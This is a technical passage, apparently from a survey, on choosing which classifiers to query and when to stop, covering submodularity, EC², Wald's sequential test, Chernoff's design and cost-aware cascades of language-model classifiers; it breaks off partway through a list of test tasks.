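Two chains that depend on each other, such as two sensors in neighbouring rooms, are enough to make subset selection NP^PP-complete.

These names classify problems by difficulty. A typical NP problem asks whether at least one setting of some yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula true. A typical PP problem asks whether more than half of all settings do. A typical NP^PP problem combines the two by asking whether some of the variables can be set so that most settings of the rest make the formula true. Selecting sources has a similar form, because the planner looks for a choice that works well on average over results it cannot control. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at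 least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that no algorithm solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

Under naive Bayes, even computing the value of one given set of sources is as hard as counting the variable settings that satisfy a logical formula. Krause and Guestrin prove that no fast algorithm can approximate this value to within any factor unless P = NP. However, the number of possible labels in their proof grows with the formula, so the proof does not rule out fast approximations for two labels. In that case, a program can divide the range of the log-odds into, say, a thousand steps and add the classifiers' weights of evidence one at a time. This makes it easy to estimate the value of twenty given classifiers, but the program still has to decide which of them to call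 and in what order.

### Diminishing returns, for sets and for policies

At each step, greedy choice takes the source with the highest immediate score, or the highest score per unit of cost. Myopic choice is the greedy rule whose score is the net value of information. Most proofs that a greedy rule comes close to the best plan rely on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which adding a source to a set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first.

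Krause and Guestrin's earlier paper, *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2005), applies this idea to sets of sources fixed in advance. If the sources are independent given the quantities of interest, information gain is submodular. A greedy rule that picks $L$ equally priced sources then gets at least $1-(1-1/L)^L$ of the information in the best set of that size. This guarantee is 75% for two sources and never falls below $1-1/e$, about 63%.

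The value of information has no such guarantee. Krause and Guestrin prove that it is not submodular, even when the sources are independent given the label, because changing a decision can take several results, as with the galaxy votes.

Golovin and Krause (2010) extended diminishing returns from sets to policies. Let $\Delta(s\mid e)$ be the expected increase in some score from consulting source $s$ after results $e$. The score is adaptive submodular if

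$$\Delta(s\mid e)\ \ge\ \Delta(s\mid e')$$

whenever $e'$ contains the results in $e$ and possibly some more. The condition must hold for every result that could occur, which is much stricter than holding on average. Suppose the score also never falls as results come in. With a fixed number of queries, the greedy policy then achieves at least 63% of the expected score of the best policy. A related theorem limits how much more the greedy policy spends than the best one to reach a given score.

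Information gain fails this condition in the screening example, even though A and B are independent given the label. B's information gain is 0.49 bits at the start but rises to 0.71 bits if A flags the message, because the flag leaves the system less certain of the label. Averaged over A's possible results, B's gain still falls. According to Aronsson and colleagues, the chance of a correct answer is not adaptive submodular either.

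### A case where greedy choice does far worse

Failing the condition does not by itself make a greedy policy bad. Golovin, Krause and Ray showed how bad it can be with a construction in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. An item has one of $m=2^q$ equally likely labels, numbered in binary with $q$ digits. It also has a hidden switch, on or off with equal probability, which has nothing to do with the label. All queries have the same price, and the system must identify the label with certainty. It can use these sources:

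- One source reveals the switch.
- For each binary digit, one source reveals whether that digit matches the switch (1 for on, 0 for off).
- For each label, one source reveals whether it is the correct one.
- An unlimited number of dummy sources always return the same result.

A good planner finds the switch first and then reads the label from the $q$ digit sources, which takes $q+1$ queries in total, or 11 for 1,024 labels.

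A greedy policy does not start this way, because neither the switch nor a digit source on its own gives any information about the label. Without the switch, a match is equally likely whether the digit is 0 or 1. Only the sources that test one label at a time have any immediate information gain or value, so the greedy policy works through the labels one by one and needs about 512 queries on average. In general, if $n=2m$ is the number of combinations of label and switch, the greedy policy uses at least $n/(4\log_2 n)$ times as many queries as the best policy, so the ratio has no upper limit.

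Using a different measure of uncertainty about the label as the score would not help. The switch source and the digit sources, like the dummies, leave the label probabilities unchanged, so any rule that ranks sources only by the label probabilities they would produce must rank all of these sources equally. If the rule ranks them above the one-label tests, it chooses among them at random and calls dummies forever.

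A myopic system also does badly on this construction when it can stop early. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and each query adds 0.001 to the loss. With 1,024 labels, testing one of them reduces the chance of a wrong answer by only 1/1,024, slightly less than the query adds. The myopic system therefore makes no queries and guesses, with an expected loss of 0.999, while the best plan identifies the label with a total loss of 0.011.

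### Scoring the pairs that still need separating

Golovin, Krause and Ray's alternative, called EC², gives credit for ruling out possibilities even when the label probabilities stay the same. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which fixes the result of every source. In the example above, a hypothesis is a label together with a switch position. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Group the hypotheses by the decision that would be best if they were true.
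2. Link every pair of hypotheses from different groups, and give the link a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
3. For each source, compute the expected weight of the links it would cut. A result cuts a link when it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses.
4. Consult the source that cuts the most weight per unit of cost, remove the hypotheses that its result rules out, and repeat until all the remaining hypotheses are in one group.

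In the 1,024-label example, the switch source and the digit sources each rule out half of the hypotheses and cut three quarters of the total weight. A source that tests a single label cuts only about 0.3% on average. EC² therefore starts with the switch or a digit and finishes in 11 queries, as the best plan does.

The score is adaptive submodular, and the paper uses this to bound the algorithm's expected cost by

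$$\Big(2\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}+1\Big)\times\text{the expected cost of the best policy},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama later found a flaw in the proof of the general theorem behind this bound, and the corrected theorem has the square of a logarithm. Some dependence on the number of hypotheses is unavoidable. Even when every hypothesis has its own decision, finding a policy whose cost ratio grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number is NP-hard.

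Noisy sources can be included by making the noise part of each hypothesis, as in "the message is a violation, A flags it and B clears it". The errors can depend on each other in any way, as long as the joint distribution is known. If the label would still be uncertain after all the queries, the algorithm's target is the decision the system would make with all the results.

This aim can conflict with keeping the total cost low. In the screening example, a system with both results would always follow B. The links between outcomes that lead to blocking and outcomes that lead to passing have a total weight of 0.177. A cuts 0.147 of this on average at a cost of 0.05, whereas B cuts all of it at a cost of 0.25. A cuts more weight per unit of cost, so EC² calls it first. But A's result never determines B's, and EC² does not stop when a further query would cost more than it could save, so it then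 calls B on every message. The total cost is 0.39 per message, compared with 0.288 for the best plan and 0.34 for B alone.

Aronsson and colleagues, who surveyed work up to 2025, conclude that EC² and its direct extensions are still the only adaptive submodular scores known to suit this kind of problem. They call EC² a surrogate because a policy can score well on it without minimising the sum of losses and query costs.

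### Guarantees for noisy sources

EC² can favour a source that returns pure noise if it is adapted to fallible sources in the obvious way, by reducing a link's weight by Bayes' rule rather than cutting the link. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) gives an example with three hypotheses, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, where the first two lead to one decision and the third to another. A coin flip halves the weight of every hypothesis whichever way it lands, so it appears to remove 0.18 of the total link weight of 0.24. A perfectly reliable test that identifies the first hypothesis removes 0.112 on average.

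Their algorithm, ECED, corrects this by discounting a hypothesis only if the result was not the most likely one under that hypothesis. It also subtracts an offset so that an uninformative source always scores zero. Chen and colleagues prove that ECED's cost is close to that of an optimal policy that must reach a somewhat lower error rate. The proof requires yes-or-no results, known error rates, and noise that is independent across sources given the hypothesis.

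The noise in this setting is persistent, meaning that repeating a query gives the same wrong answer, as it would with a deterministic classifier. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) also covers persistent noise and gives guarantees that weaken gradually as more results become unpredictable. In tests on identifying toxic chemicals and learning linear classifiers, its algorithms had costs close to the theoretical minimum.

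*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that ordinary greedy information gain can gather nearly as much information as possible under persistent noise if the results are sufficiently separable, meaning that the noise does not make different true answers look too much alike. When separability is too low, the greedy policy can fail to pick informative tests. Chen and colleagues add that the result assumes independence given the label, which the switch in the counterexample violates.

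That guarantee concerns how much the system learns from a given number of queries. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, instead bound the number of queries that the greedy policy needs. They assume that until the system has identified the label, some available yes-or-no test always has a probability of "yes" within $\delta$ of one half. If the label determines every test result, the average number of queries is at most

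$$\frac{H(Y)}{h(\tfrac12+\delta)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label and $h(q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no result with probability $q$. No policy can average fewer than $H(Y)$ queries. Even with $\delta=0.4$, so that the most balanced test might split 90 to 10, greedy choice needs at most 2.1 times this minimum.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked the assumption on two image datasets with many labels. They found $\delta=0.22$ for bird species and 0.17 for kinds of animals, which puts greedy choice within 17% and 9% of the minimum, respectively. This may explain why information gain often works well in practice despite the bad cases. The bound does not apply to the 1,024-label counterexample because the label does not determine the results of its balanced sources, and the sources that do depend only on the label split the possibilities very unevenly.

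When each result is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes $H(Y)/\big(h(\tfrac12+\delta)-h(\varepsilon)\big)$. It is much less useful for two labels, because results become more predictable as confidence rises. Suppose the platform wants 99% confidence and has many independent classifiers that are each right 95% of the time. Just before confidence reaches 99%, the next classifier's result is about 94% predictable, and the bound is roughly 19 calls per message, although two or three would normally be enough.

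### What the guarantees are worth for trained classifiers

**Known error rates.** All of these guarantees measure cost under the probabilities in the system's model, so a policy can be close to optimal for the model and still do badly in practice. Better planning does not remove this problem. An exact planner whose model assumed independent errors would overvalue an unnoticed copy of A, as myopic choice did.

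The guarantees for ECED and for greedy information gain assume independent noise, so they do not cover classifiers that share errors for reasons missing from the model. This is a serious restriction because Kohli found correlated errors among language models. A developer can partly meet ECED's premise by adding a hidden item type, such as "sarcastic", to the hypothesis. The classifiers' errors then need to be independent only among items with the same label and type. EC² allows any dependence, but it requires the probability of every combination of results, which is hard to estimate when some combinations are rare.

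**Few hypotheses.** For noisy classifiers, the number of hypotheses grows so quickly that the EC² bound is too loose to be useful. If $n$ equally priced yes-or-no classifiers can produce any combination of results, there are $2^n$ combinations, and the least likely has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The factor in the original bound is therefore at least $1.39n+1$. But calling every classifier costs at most $n$ times as much as any plan that calls at least one. With twenty classifiers, the bound allows EC² to spend more than 28 times the optimum, while calling all twenty costs at most 20 times the optimum. The corrected, squared form is weaker still. The bound is more informative when a modest number of hypotheses predict the results of many sources, as when a technician tests for one of fifty known faults in a machine.

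For a small pool, a developer can measure how much greedy choice loses instead of relying on a bound. Twelve yes-or-no classifiers have only 531,441 states, so a program can solve the recursion exactly and compare the best plan's expected total with the greedy policy's. Both totals come from the same model, so any difference between them is due to planning alone. If the difference is small, the developer's time is better spent estimating how the classifiers err together.

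## When to stop, and what is gained by asking in sequence

Solving the recursion shows exactly when to stop, but this is practical mainly for small pools, so many systems use a simpler stopping rule. The oldest such rule, from the 1940s, is optimal when there are two labels and a single source that the system can consult any number of times.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test. The test adds up the same weights of evidence that Heckerman and colleagues use, $\ln\big(P(x\mid\text{violation})/P(x\mid\text{acceptable})\big)$ for each result $x$, to get a running total $L$. If the results are independent given the label, Bayes' rule makes the log-odds of a violation equal to $\delta+L$, where $\delta$ is the prior log-odds. A system that must be at least $1-\alpha$ sure of its answer therefore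 stops at one of two boundaries:

$$L\ge\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\delta\ \ (\text{answer "violation"}),\qquad L\le-\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\delta\ \ (\text{answer "acceptable"}).$$

Suppose the platform had an unlimited supply of classifiers with A's error rates, all independent given the label. A flag adds 1.50 to the total and a clearance subtracts 2.08. With a prior of 0.2 and a required confidence of 99%, the boundaries are 5.98 and −3.21, so the test ends after four flags in a row or two clearances in a row, and takes longer if the results are mixed.

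On a violation, each call adds an average of 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 = 1.15 to the total. Dividing the distance to the upper boundary by this figure gives about 5.2 calls. The same calculation for an acceptable message gives 2.4. The true averages are about 5.3 and 3.0, mainly because the last result usually takes the total past the boundary instead of exactly to it.

The boundaries also limit the error rates. Any sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least $e^{5.98}\approx396$ times as likely for a violation as for an acceptable message. The test therefore wrongly blocks at most one acceptable message in 396.

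In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever label is correct.

When the losses from mistakes and queries are known, the best plan still has two boundaries, and those losses determine where they lie. With the screening losses and a loss of 0.05 per call, solving the recursion for the A-like classifiers gives a plan that passes a message when the probability of a violation falls below about 0.02 and blocks it above about 0.9. Passing requires more certainty than blocking because the loss from a miss is five times the loss from a wrongful block. The plan's total loss, including calls, is about 0.18 per message, compared with 0.19 for a plan that requires 99% confidence before either passing or blocking.

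### Choosing the source as well as the stopping point

Herman Chernoff extended the problem in 1959 to an experimenter who also chooses which experiment to run next. The key quantity is the average evidence that source $s$ provides for the true label $y$ against the other label $y'$:

$$I_{s,y}=\sum_x P_s(x\mid y)\,\ln\frac{P_s(x\mid y)}{P_s(x\mid y')}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for a single source it can differ greatly between the two labels. Suppose a strict classifier catches 99% of violations but clears only 60% of acceptable messages, while a lenient one catches 60% of violations and clears 99% of acceptable messages. The strict classifier provides 2.09 units of evidence per call on acceptable messages and 0.86 on violations. The figures are reversed for the lenient classifier. The strict classifier is therefore better for confirming that a message is acceptable,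 even though it flags too much, because it rarely clears a violation and so its clearances are strong evidence.

Chernoff's procedure treats the label with the most support so far as true and picks the source with the highest $I_{s,y}$ for that label, or the highest $I_{s,y}$ per unit of cost if costs differ. It stops when the expected loss from a wrong answer is about as small as the cost of another observation. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) reports that as the cost $c$ of an observation approaches zero, the expected total cost approaches $-c\ln c$ divided by the best available evidence rate. It also reports that any procedure that does substantially better under one hypothesis must do worse by an order of magnitude under some other hypothesis. The original proof covered a finite number of hypotheses, and *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely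 Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended it to infinitely many.

Chernoff's rule can perform poorly at the start, because it gives an estimate from three observations as much weight as one from three hundred. In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) simulated the search for one odd coin among three, stopping at odds of 99 to 1. Chernoff's rule took 201 tosses on average. A rule based on reducing entropy took 140, although large-sample theory predicted that it would be less efficient than Chernoff's. A version of Chernoff's rule that always tossed the coin second most likely to be the odd one took 115.

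### Four rules for stopping

A posterior threshold stops when the most probable label reaches a set probability. A margin rule, one of the two tests that Gao and Koller used, stops when the difference in probability between the top two labels is large enough. With two labels the rules are equivalent, since a margin of 0.9 means a top probability of 0.95. With three or more they can differ, because a leading label at 0.6 has a margin of 0.2 if one other label has the remaining 0.4, but a margin of 0.4 if the remainder is split equally between two labels.

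The third rule, Gao and Koller's other test, stops when the latest result has barely changed the posterior. A fourth rule stops when no source is worth its price. The table applies all four rules to the screening example after one call, when the system can still consult the other classifier at its original price. The third rule stops if the relative entropy between the old and new posteriors is below 0.1.

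| Result so far | Probability of a violation | 99% threshold | Margin of 0.9 | Small change | Value below price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 0.53 | call B | call B | call B | call B |
| A clears | 0.03 | call B | answer | call B | answer |
| B flags | 0.83 | call A | call A | call A | answer |
| B clears | 0.013 | call A | answer | call A | answer |

The last column matches the exact solution in every row. The 99% threshold leads to another call every time. After B clears a message, the probability that it is acceptable is 98.7%, just below the threshold, so the system calls A for 0.05 units, although neither result from A can change the decision. B clears 770 of every thousand messages, so these calls would waste 38.5 units.

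A confidence threshold makes sense if a contract or regulation sets a maximum error rate, because the required confidence is then part of the task. Otherwise the threshold is a substitute for losses and prices, and it can be too high or too low. Comparing value with price can also fail if the system looks only one step ahead. As the galaxy votes showed, the system can then stop when no single result would change the decision but several together would.

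### When no affordable result can change the decision

A system can guard against both errors by checking whether its whole remaining budget could change the decision. After B clears a message, for example, one flag from a classifier like A would leave the decision unchanged, but two would reverse it. If the budget allows only one such call, the system should therefore stop. If it allows two, the decision could still change, but stopping may be right if that change is too unlikely to justify the calls.

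*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of check in a system called PORTAL. Developers can adjust a deployed image classifier as new images arrive, for example by recalculating the statistics it uses to normalise its inputs. An adjustment that helps on one batch can make the classifier worse on the next. For each batch, PORTAL chooses among several versions of the classifier and can first buy the correct labels of a few images. The decision to stop buying labels has the same structure, although the uncertainty is about which version is most accurate rather than about one item's label.

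PORTAL groups images by the versions' predictions, so one label updates the estimated accuracy of every version. To test whether a rival can still overtake the leader, it assumes that every further label on which the two disagree favours the rival. If no rival can overtake the leader under this assumption, the remaining labels have no value for the current choice.

A second check limits the value of any further labels, however cleverly the system chooses them. Let $\mu$ be the leader's estimated accuracy, $d_a$ its estimated lead over rival $a$, and $s_a$ the standard deviation of that lead. The expected gain in accuracy from further labels is at most

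$$\min\Big\{1-\mu,\ \sum_a\frac{\sqrt{d_a^2+s_a^2}-d_a}{2}\Big\}.$$

Each term in the sum bounds the gain from learning exactly how one rival compares with the leader. If the only rival is 5 percentage points behind with a standard deviation of 5 points, further labels can add at most about 1 point of accuracy. The system should stop if the next label costs more than that gain is worth.

On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, PORTAL bought 140 labels and reached 59.35% accuracy. A rule that stopped at a set confidence reached 59.39% but bought 392.8 labels on average. The saving came from the first check, and removing the second changed nothing at the main label price. In a follow-up test, buying five more labels past the point where the first check would have stopped changed the choice in 0.31% of cases and left average accuracy the same.

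These checks can fail when the evidence behind the estimates is outdated or biased. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed which labels went with which predictions. When the system kept all its old evidence, its estimated confidence in its choice was so high that it requested no labels, and its accuracy fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Giving old evidence less weight brought accuracy back to 67.66%. More labels also do not help if they come from unrepresentative images. Suppose one version is 2 points better, but biased sampling makes it look 1 point worse on average, and a single comparison has a standard deviation of 50 points. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the system picks the wrong version 58% of the time with 100 labels and 84% of the time with 2,500.

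### Two specialists among many language models

Li and colleagues apply Chernoff's approach to a pool of language models that classify items into two labels. Each model has a fee, an average response time and two accuracies, one per label, all above one half and known in advance. The system chooses one model to query at a time and may query the same model repeatedly, with each call treated as new evidence. It doesn't choose when to stop, because it must do so as soon as the posterior probability of either label reaches $1-\alpha$. The aim is to minimise the expected fees plus a penalty $g$ on the total waiting time, where $g$ is proportional to that time raised to a power $\rho\ge1$.

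The central assumption is that outputs are independent given the label, even when they come from repeated calls to one model. Response times must also carry no information about the label.

**The lower bound.** Let $n_{s,y}$ be the expected number of calls to model $s$ on items with label $y$. By the time the system stops, it has gathered $\sum_s I_{s,y}n_{s,y}$ units of evidence for the true label on average. To reach the boundary, this must be at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ minus a constant that does not depend on $\alpha$. No policy can therefore have a lower expected cost than the solution of

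$$\min_{n\ge0}\ \sum_y p(y)\Big[\sum_s c_s n_{s,y}+g\Big(\sum_s\mu_s n_{s,y}\Big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_s I_{s,y}n_{s,y}=\ln\frac1\alpha-\text{constant}\ \text{ for each }y,$$

where $c_s$ is the fee and $\mu_s$ the average response time.

The system must gather a fixed amount of evidence for each label. If the waiting penalty is linear, the total cost is lowest when all of that evidence comes from the model with the lowest cost per unit of evidence. Li and colleagues show that one model per label is also enough for a steeper penalty once $\alpha$ is small enough. With two labels, the system therefore needs at most two models, however large the pool.

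The bound describes a planner that knows the true label and picks the model accordingly. A real system doesn't know the label, so under the two-specialist rule it picks the model based on the evidence. While "violation" is the more probable label, it queries the specialist for confirming violations. Otherwise, it queries the specialist for confirming acceptable messages.

The proof that this comes close to the bound uses the fact that each answer moves the total towards the true label on average, whichever specialist the system queries. The total would stay on the wrong side for long only after an unlikely run of misleading answers, so the expected number of calls to the wrong specialist stays below a constant, no matter how small $\alpha$ is. The number of calls overall grows with $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the share that go to the wrong specialist shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ does. The amount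 by which the last answer pushes the total past the boundary is also bounded.

The relative gap to the best policy shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error. Tightening $\alpha$ from 1% to one in a million raises $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from 4.6 to 13.8, which reduces the gap only to about a third of its size.

The exactly optimal policy can be much more complicated. Li and colleagues construct pools of models with the same fee and speed in which this policy almost always uses every model when one of the labels is true. An answer for that label moves the total by the same amount whichever model gives it, but answers for the other label differ in strength. At each point, the best model is the first whose contrary answer would be strong enough to end the test at the opposite boundary. The construction involves many models only when the permitted error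 is extremely small. It has five models at a permitted error of about one in 72 billion and two at 1%.

**One source or two.** In the paper's worked example, two models have the same fee and speed. The first provides 5 units of evidence per call if label 1 is true and 1 unit if label 2 is true, and the second does the reverse. The labels are equally common. A system that uses only one model needs five times as many calls on half of the items, so it costs three times as much as a system that uses both if the waiting penalty is linear, and thirteen times as much if the penalty is quadratic.

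Only unusually specialised models have these ratios. To provide 5 units on one label and 1 on the other, a model must correctly label about 63% of items with the first label and wrongly assign that label to only about one in 7,700 of the rest. For the strict and lenient classifiers above, at equal prices and with equally common labels, using only one would cost about 1.7 times as much in the limit as using both. In the screening example, A provides more evidence per unit of cost than B for both labels, so adding B would have no benefit in the limit.

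Li and colleagues compare the best sequential plan with the best plan that fixes the number of calls to each model in advance. When there is no penalty for waiting and every answer is only slightly better than a guess, the cost of the fixed plan approaches four times that of the sequential one as the permitted error approaches zero.

The factor of four comes from the spread of the evidence. If each weak answer adds $I$ to the total on average, the variance of its contribution is about $2I$. After $n$ answers, the total has a mean of $nI$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2nI}$. A fixed plan needs enough answers that the total almost never ends up on the wrong side of zero, which requires $nI\approx4\ln(1/\alpha)$. A sequential test stops when the total reaches a boundary at about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so it needs only $nI\approx\ln(1/\alpha)$ on average. It makes many calls on the few items with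 misleading early answers, while the fixed plan makes that many on every item.

At realistic error rates, the saving is smaller. For weak answers and equally common labels, the same normal approximation gives a ratio of 2.0 at a permitted error of 5%, 2.4 at 1% and 3.3 at one in a million.

Li and colleagues had 18 language models judge 1,084 proposed solutions to university-level mathematics questions as correct or incorrect. They measured each model's two accuracies, fee and response times, and used these to simulate the two-specialist rule up to a million times per setting. They then compared the rule's cost with that of a near-exact solution of the recursion that could use all 18 models. With a linear waiting penalty, the rule's extra cost was largest at the loosest error limit and only a few percent at stricter ones.

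The simulation drew a true label at random, then drew every answer independently using the measured accuracies. It therefore shows that two specialists are nearly as good as 18 if the central assumption holds. It does not test that assumption, because it did not query a model twice about the same solution within a run.

### What fails if repeated answers share their errors

Chernoff pointed out this limit in 1973. Most of the theory covers experiments whose results are independent once the experimenter has chosen them. He contrasted these with medical diagnosis and with classifying a recorded cardiogram by computing one feature after another, where repetition "is useless" except for correcting experimental error. Running a language model on the same text again is closer to the cardiogram case, because its answers are usually independent only given the item.

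The earlier model is right 98% of the time on easy messages and 30% of the time on the hard fifth, for an overall accuracy of 84.4%. If the labels are equally common, a system that treats the model's repeated answers as independent given the label must call it until one answer leads by three to reach 99% confidence. Its predicted error rate is then 0.6%. But on hard messages, the wrong answer reaches a lead of three first 93% of the time. As a result, the system is wrong on 18.5% of all messages, compared with 15.6% for a single call, even though it makes 3.8 calls per message on average.

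Requiring more confidence increases the error rate. With a required lead of five, it rises to 19.7%, close to the share of messages that are hard. The lower bound also no longer applies, because the extra answers do not provide the evidence the calculation assumes.

Switching between specialists offers limited protection. Once the first model misclassifies a message, the evidence favours the wrong label, and the rule keeps querying the specialist for that label. The rule may never query the other model, which might have classified the message differently. Even if it does, both models may make the same error, as Kohli's nine judges often did.

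A developer can test the assumption without labels by asking a model twice about each of a few hundred items. In the example, the two answers would agree 74% of the time if they were independent given the label, but they agree 88% of the time.

The assumption is more plausible when each query examines something new. For instance, a platform deciding whether an account is sending spam can classify a different message each time. A joke that misleads the classifier in one message may not appear in the next, although an account with an unusual style could still cause repeated errors.

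### Stopping at the most frequent answer

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, rely only on independence given the item, but their goal is weaker. Their method samples one language model repeatedly and stops when it has probably found the model's most frequent answer, which need not be correct. For the sarcastic message that a model calls a violation 70% of the time, returning "violation" counts as a success.

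With two possible answers, the rule is again Wald's. If the model gives its more frequent answer with probability $p_1$, sampling stops when one answer leads by at least

$$\frac{\ln\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)}{\ln\big(p_1/(1-p_1)\big)}$$

votes, rounded up, where $\delta$ is now the permitted chance of picking the less frequent answer. At $\delta=5\%$, the required lead is four votes if $p_1=0.7$ and two if $p_1=0.9$.

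The system doesn't know in advance which answer is most frequent, but it can learn from earlier questions how concentrated the model's answers tend to be. With many possible answers, the exact posterior takes too much computation, because the number of ways to match observed answers to frequencies grows factorially. Huang and colleagues therefore count only the two leading answers separately and combine the rest. If the frequencies are known, this approximation needs no more samples than the exact method as the required confidence approaches 100%. In a synthetic test with eight answers and a 95% target, it took 12.4 samples on average, compared with 24.6 for a standard method that uses no prior information. It found the most frequent answer 96.4% of the time, while the standard method overshot the target by more, at 99.5%.

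Their tests on real questions show how often the most frequent answer can be wrong. They used recorded answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to commonsense questions, and learned the typical answer frequencies from other questions. With a 99% target, the method found the model's most frequent answer 99.5% of the time, using 6.2 samples per question, but the answer it returned was correct only 88.1% of the time. With a 95% target, it stopped after one sample and was correct 86.3% of the time. The roughly five extra samples raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. If a wrong answer loses 1 unit, each extra sample was worth about 0.003, so further sampling is worthwhile only if a call costs less than that.

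Across the three models tested, the most frequent answer was correct on 87.6% of these questions, and one of the two most frequent answers was correct on 93.3%. A different source that could reliably choose between the top two would therefore raise accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points, a gain that more voting by the same model could not provide.

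## Language models as the classifiers consulted

A team can create a text classifier without training a model by giving a language model an instruction, such as a list of rules and a request to say whether a message breaks them. Changing the model, the wording or the time allowed for reasoning gives another classifier, so a large pool takes little effort to build. Using the pool costs more than building it because every call has a fee, and models differ greatly in price and accuracy.

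On Gao and Koller's small datasets in 2011, choosing among the classifiers took longer than running them all. With language models, running the classifiers takes longer, because a model can take seconds to answer, while the program that Khalaf and colleagues use to plan the calls runs on an ordinary processor.

Language models can give the same input different labels on different calls, because developers rarely turn off random sampling. The system then has to decide whether a second call, to the same model or another, is worth the fee.

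### What each scheme can adapt to

A majority vote calls the same models on every item and returns the most frequent verdict. Routing uses the item's text to pick one model before any model has answered. If $\hat q_i(x)$ is the predicted quality of model $i$'s answer to item $x$ and $\hat c_i(x)$ is the predicted cost, the router picks the model with the highest

$$\hat q_i(x)-\lambda\,\hat c_i(x).$$

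Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) prove in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* that this rule gives the best average predicted quality for a fixed budget, provided the router sometimes chooses at random between tied models.

A router cannot respond to a bad answer, and a cascade can respond only by moving to the next model in a fixed order. Dekoninck and colleagues propose cascade routing, which can choose any remaining model after each answer. A full value-of-information policy can do this too, and it combines all the answers into one posterior.

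| Scheme | What the text can affect | What earlier outputs can affect | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | nothing | nothing | most frequent verdict |
| Routing | which model to call | nothing | that model's verdict |
| Cascade | sometimes the order | whether to continue | last model's verdict |
| Cascade routing | which model to call | which model to call next, and when to stop | verdict with the highest estimated quality |
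| Full policy | which model to call, if any | which model to call next, and when to stop | label with the lowest expected loss given all outputs |

Each of the other schemes is a restricted version of the full policy, so with correct probabilities the full policy's expected total of losses and query costs is no higher than theirs. But the full policy also needs the most probabilities, and errors in them can cancel its advantage, so only experiments can show which scheme does better.

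The best-known early cascade of language models is FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in 2023. It calls commercial models one after another, usually starting with a cheap one. A trained scorer rates the reliability of each answer, and the system returns the first answer with a high enough score. Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, cite it as evidence that cascades can cut costs substantially while keeping or improving quality.

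FrugalGPT and many later cascades return the last model's answer and discard the earlier ones. If the verdicts are yes-or-no and independent given the label, discarding the earlier answers does not make the final label worse, as long as the system makes only worthwhile calls. If blocking the message were still the best decision after the last model cleared it, blocking would also be best after a flag, so the last call could not have changed the decision and was not worth making. In the screening example, the best plan calls B after a flag from A and then always follows B.

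Ignoring earlier answers does more harm when the cascade decides whether to continue. Suppose the two labels are equally common and three models each label 80% of items correctly, with independent errors and uninformative confidence scores. A cascade that uses only the current model's confidence is right 80% of the time wherever it stops. A policy that also uses earlier labels can call two models, stop if they agree, and call the third if they disagree. It is right 89.6% of the time and averages 2.32 calls. Both return the last model's label, so the gain comes from using the earlier label to decide when to stop. When models return graded scores, earlier outputs can also change the final label, because a strong early score can outweigh a weak late one.

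### A plan computed for each item

Khalaf and colleagues built a full policy for tasks with two labels. They call it a circuit, and it works as follows:

1. Developers run every model in the pool on a set of labelled items and record the outputs.
2. A small embedding model converts each item's text into 1,024 numbers.
3. A neural network learns to predict the label and the remaining outputs from these numbers and any outputs so far. During training it sees a random subset of each item's outputs, so it learns to make predictions at any stage of a sequence.
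4. For a new item, a program puts the network's probabilities into the exact recursion described earlier. The solution says which model to call first, what to do after each verdict, and when to stop.

The network represents shared errors through up to eight hidden item types. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability, judged from the text alone, that the item has type $t$, and let $\mu_{jt}$ be the probability that model $j$ returns 1 on an item with that text and type. After outputs $x_j$ from the models called so far, the probability of type $t$ is proportional to

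$$\rho_t\prod_j \mu_{jt}^{\,x_j}(1-\mu_{jt})^{1-x_j}.$$

Each verdict therefore changes the forecasts for the other models. Suppose an item is equally likely to be one of two types, and two models each flag 90% of items of the first type and 30% of the second. Before any call, each model has a 60% chance of flagging the item. If the first model flags it, the probability that it is of the first type rises to 75%, and the chance that the second model will flag it also rises to 75%.

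The weight $\lambda$ on query costs is used only in the last step, so the same fitted network works for every budget. Because the network can predict the label from the text, the policy can also answer without calling any model. It always does so when $\lambda$ times the cost of the cheapest call is at least one half, because with two labels even perfect information is never worth more than one half here.

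Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks:

- judging whether an AI agent planned the right tool calls
- detecting unsafe chatbot replies
- answering reasoning questions with two options
- making a mixture of decisions, such as whether a tweet is sarcastic
- checking health advice against physicians' criteria
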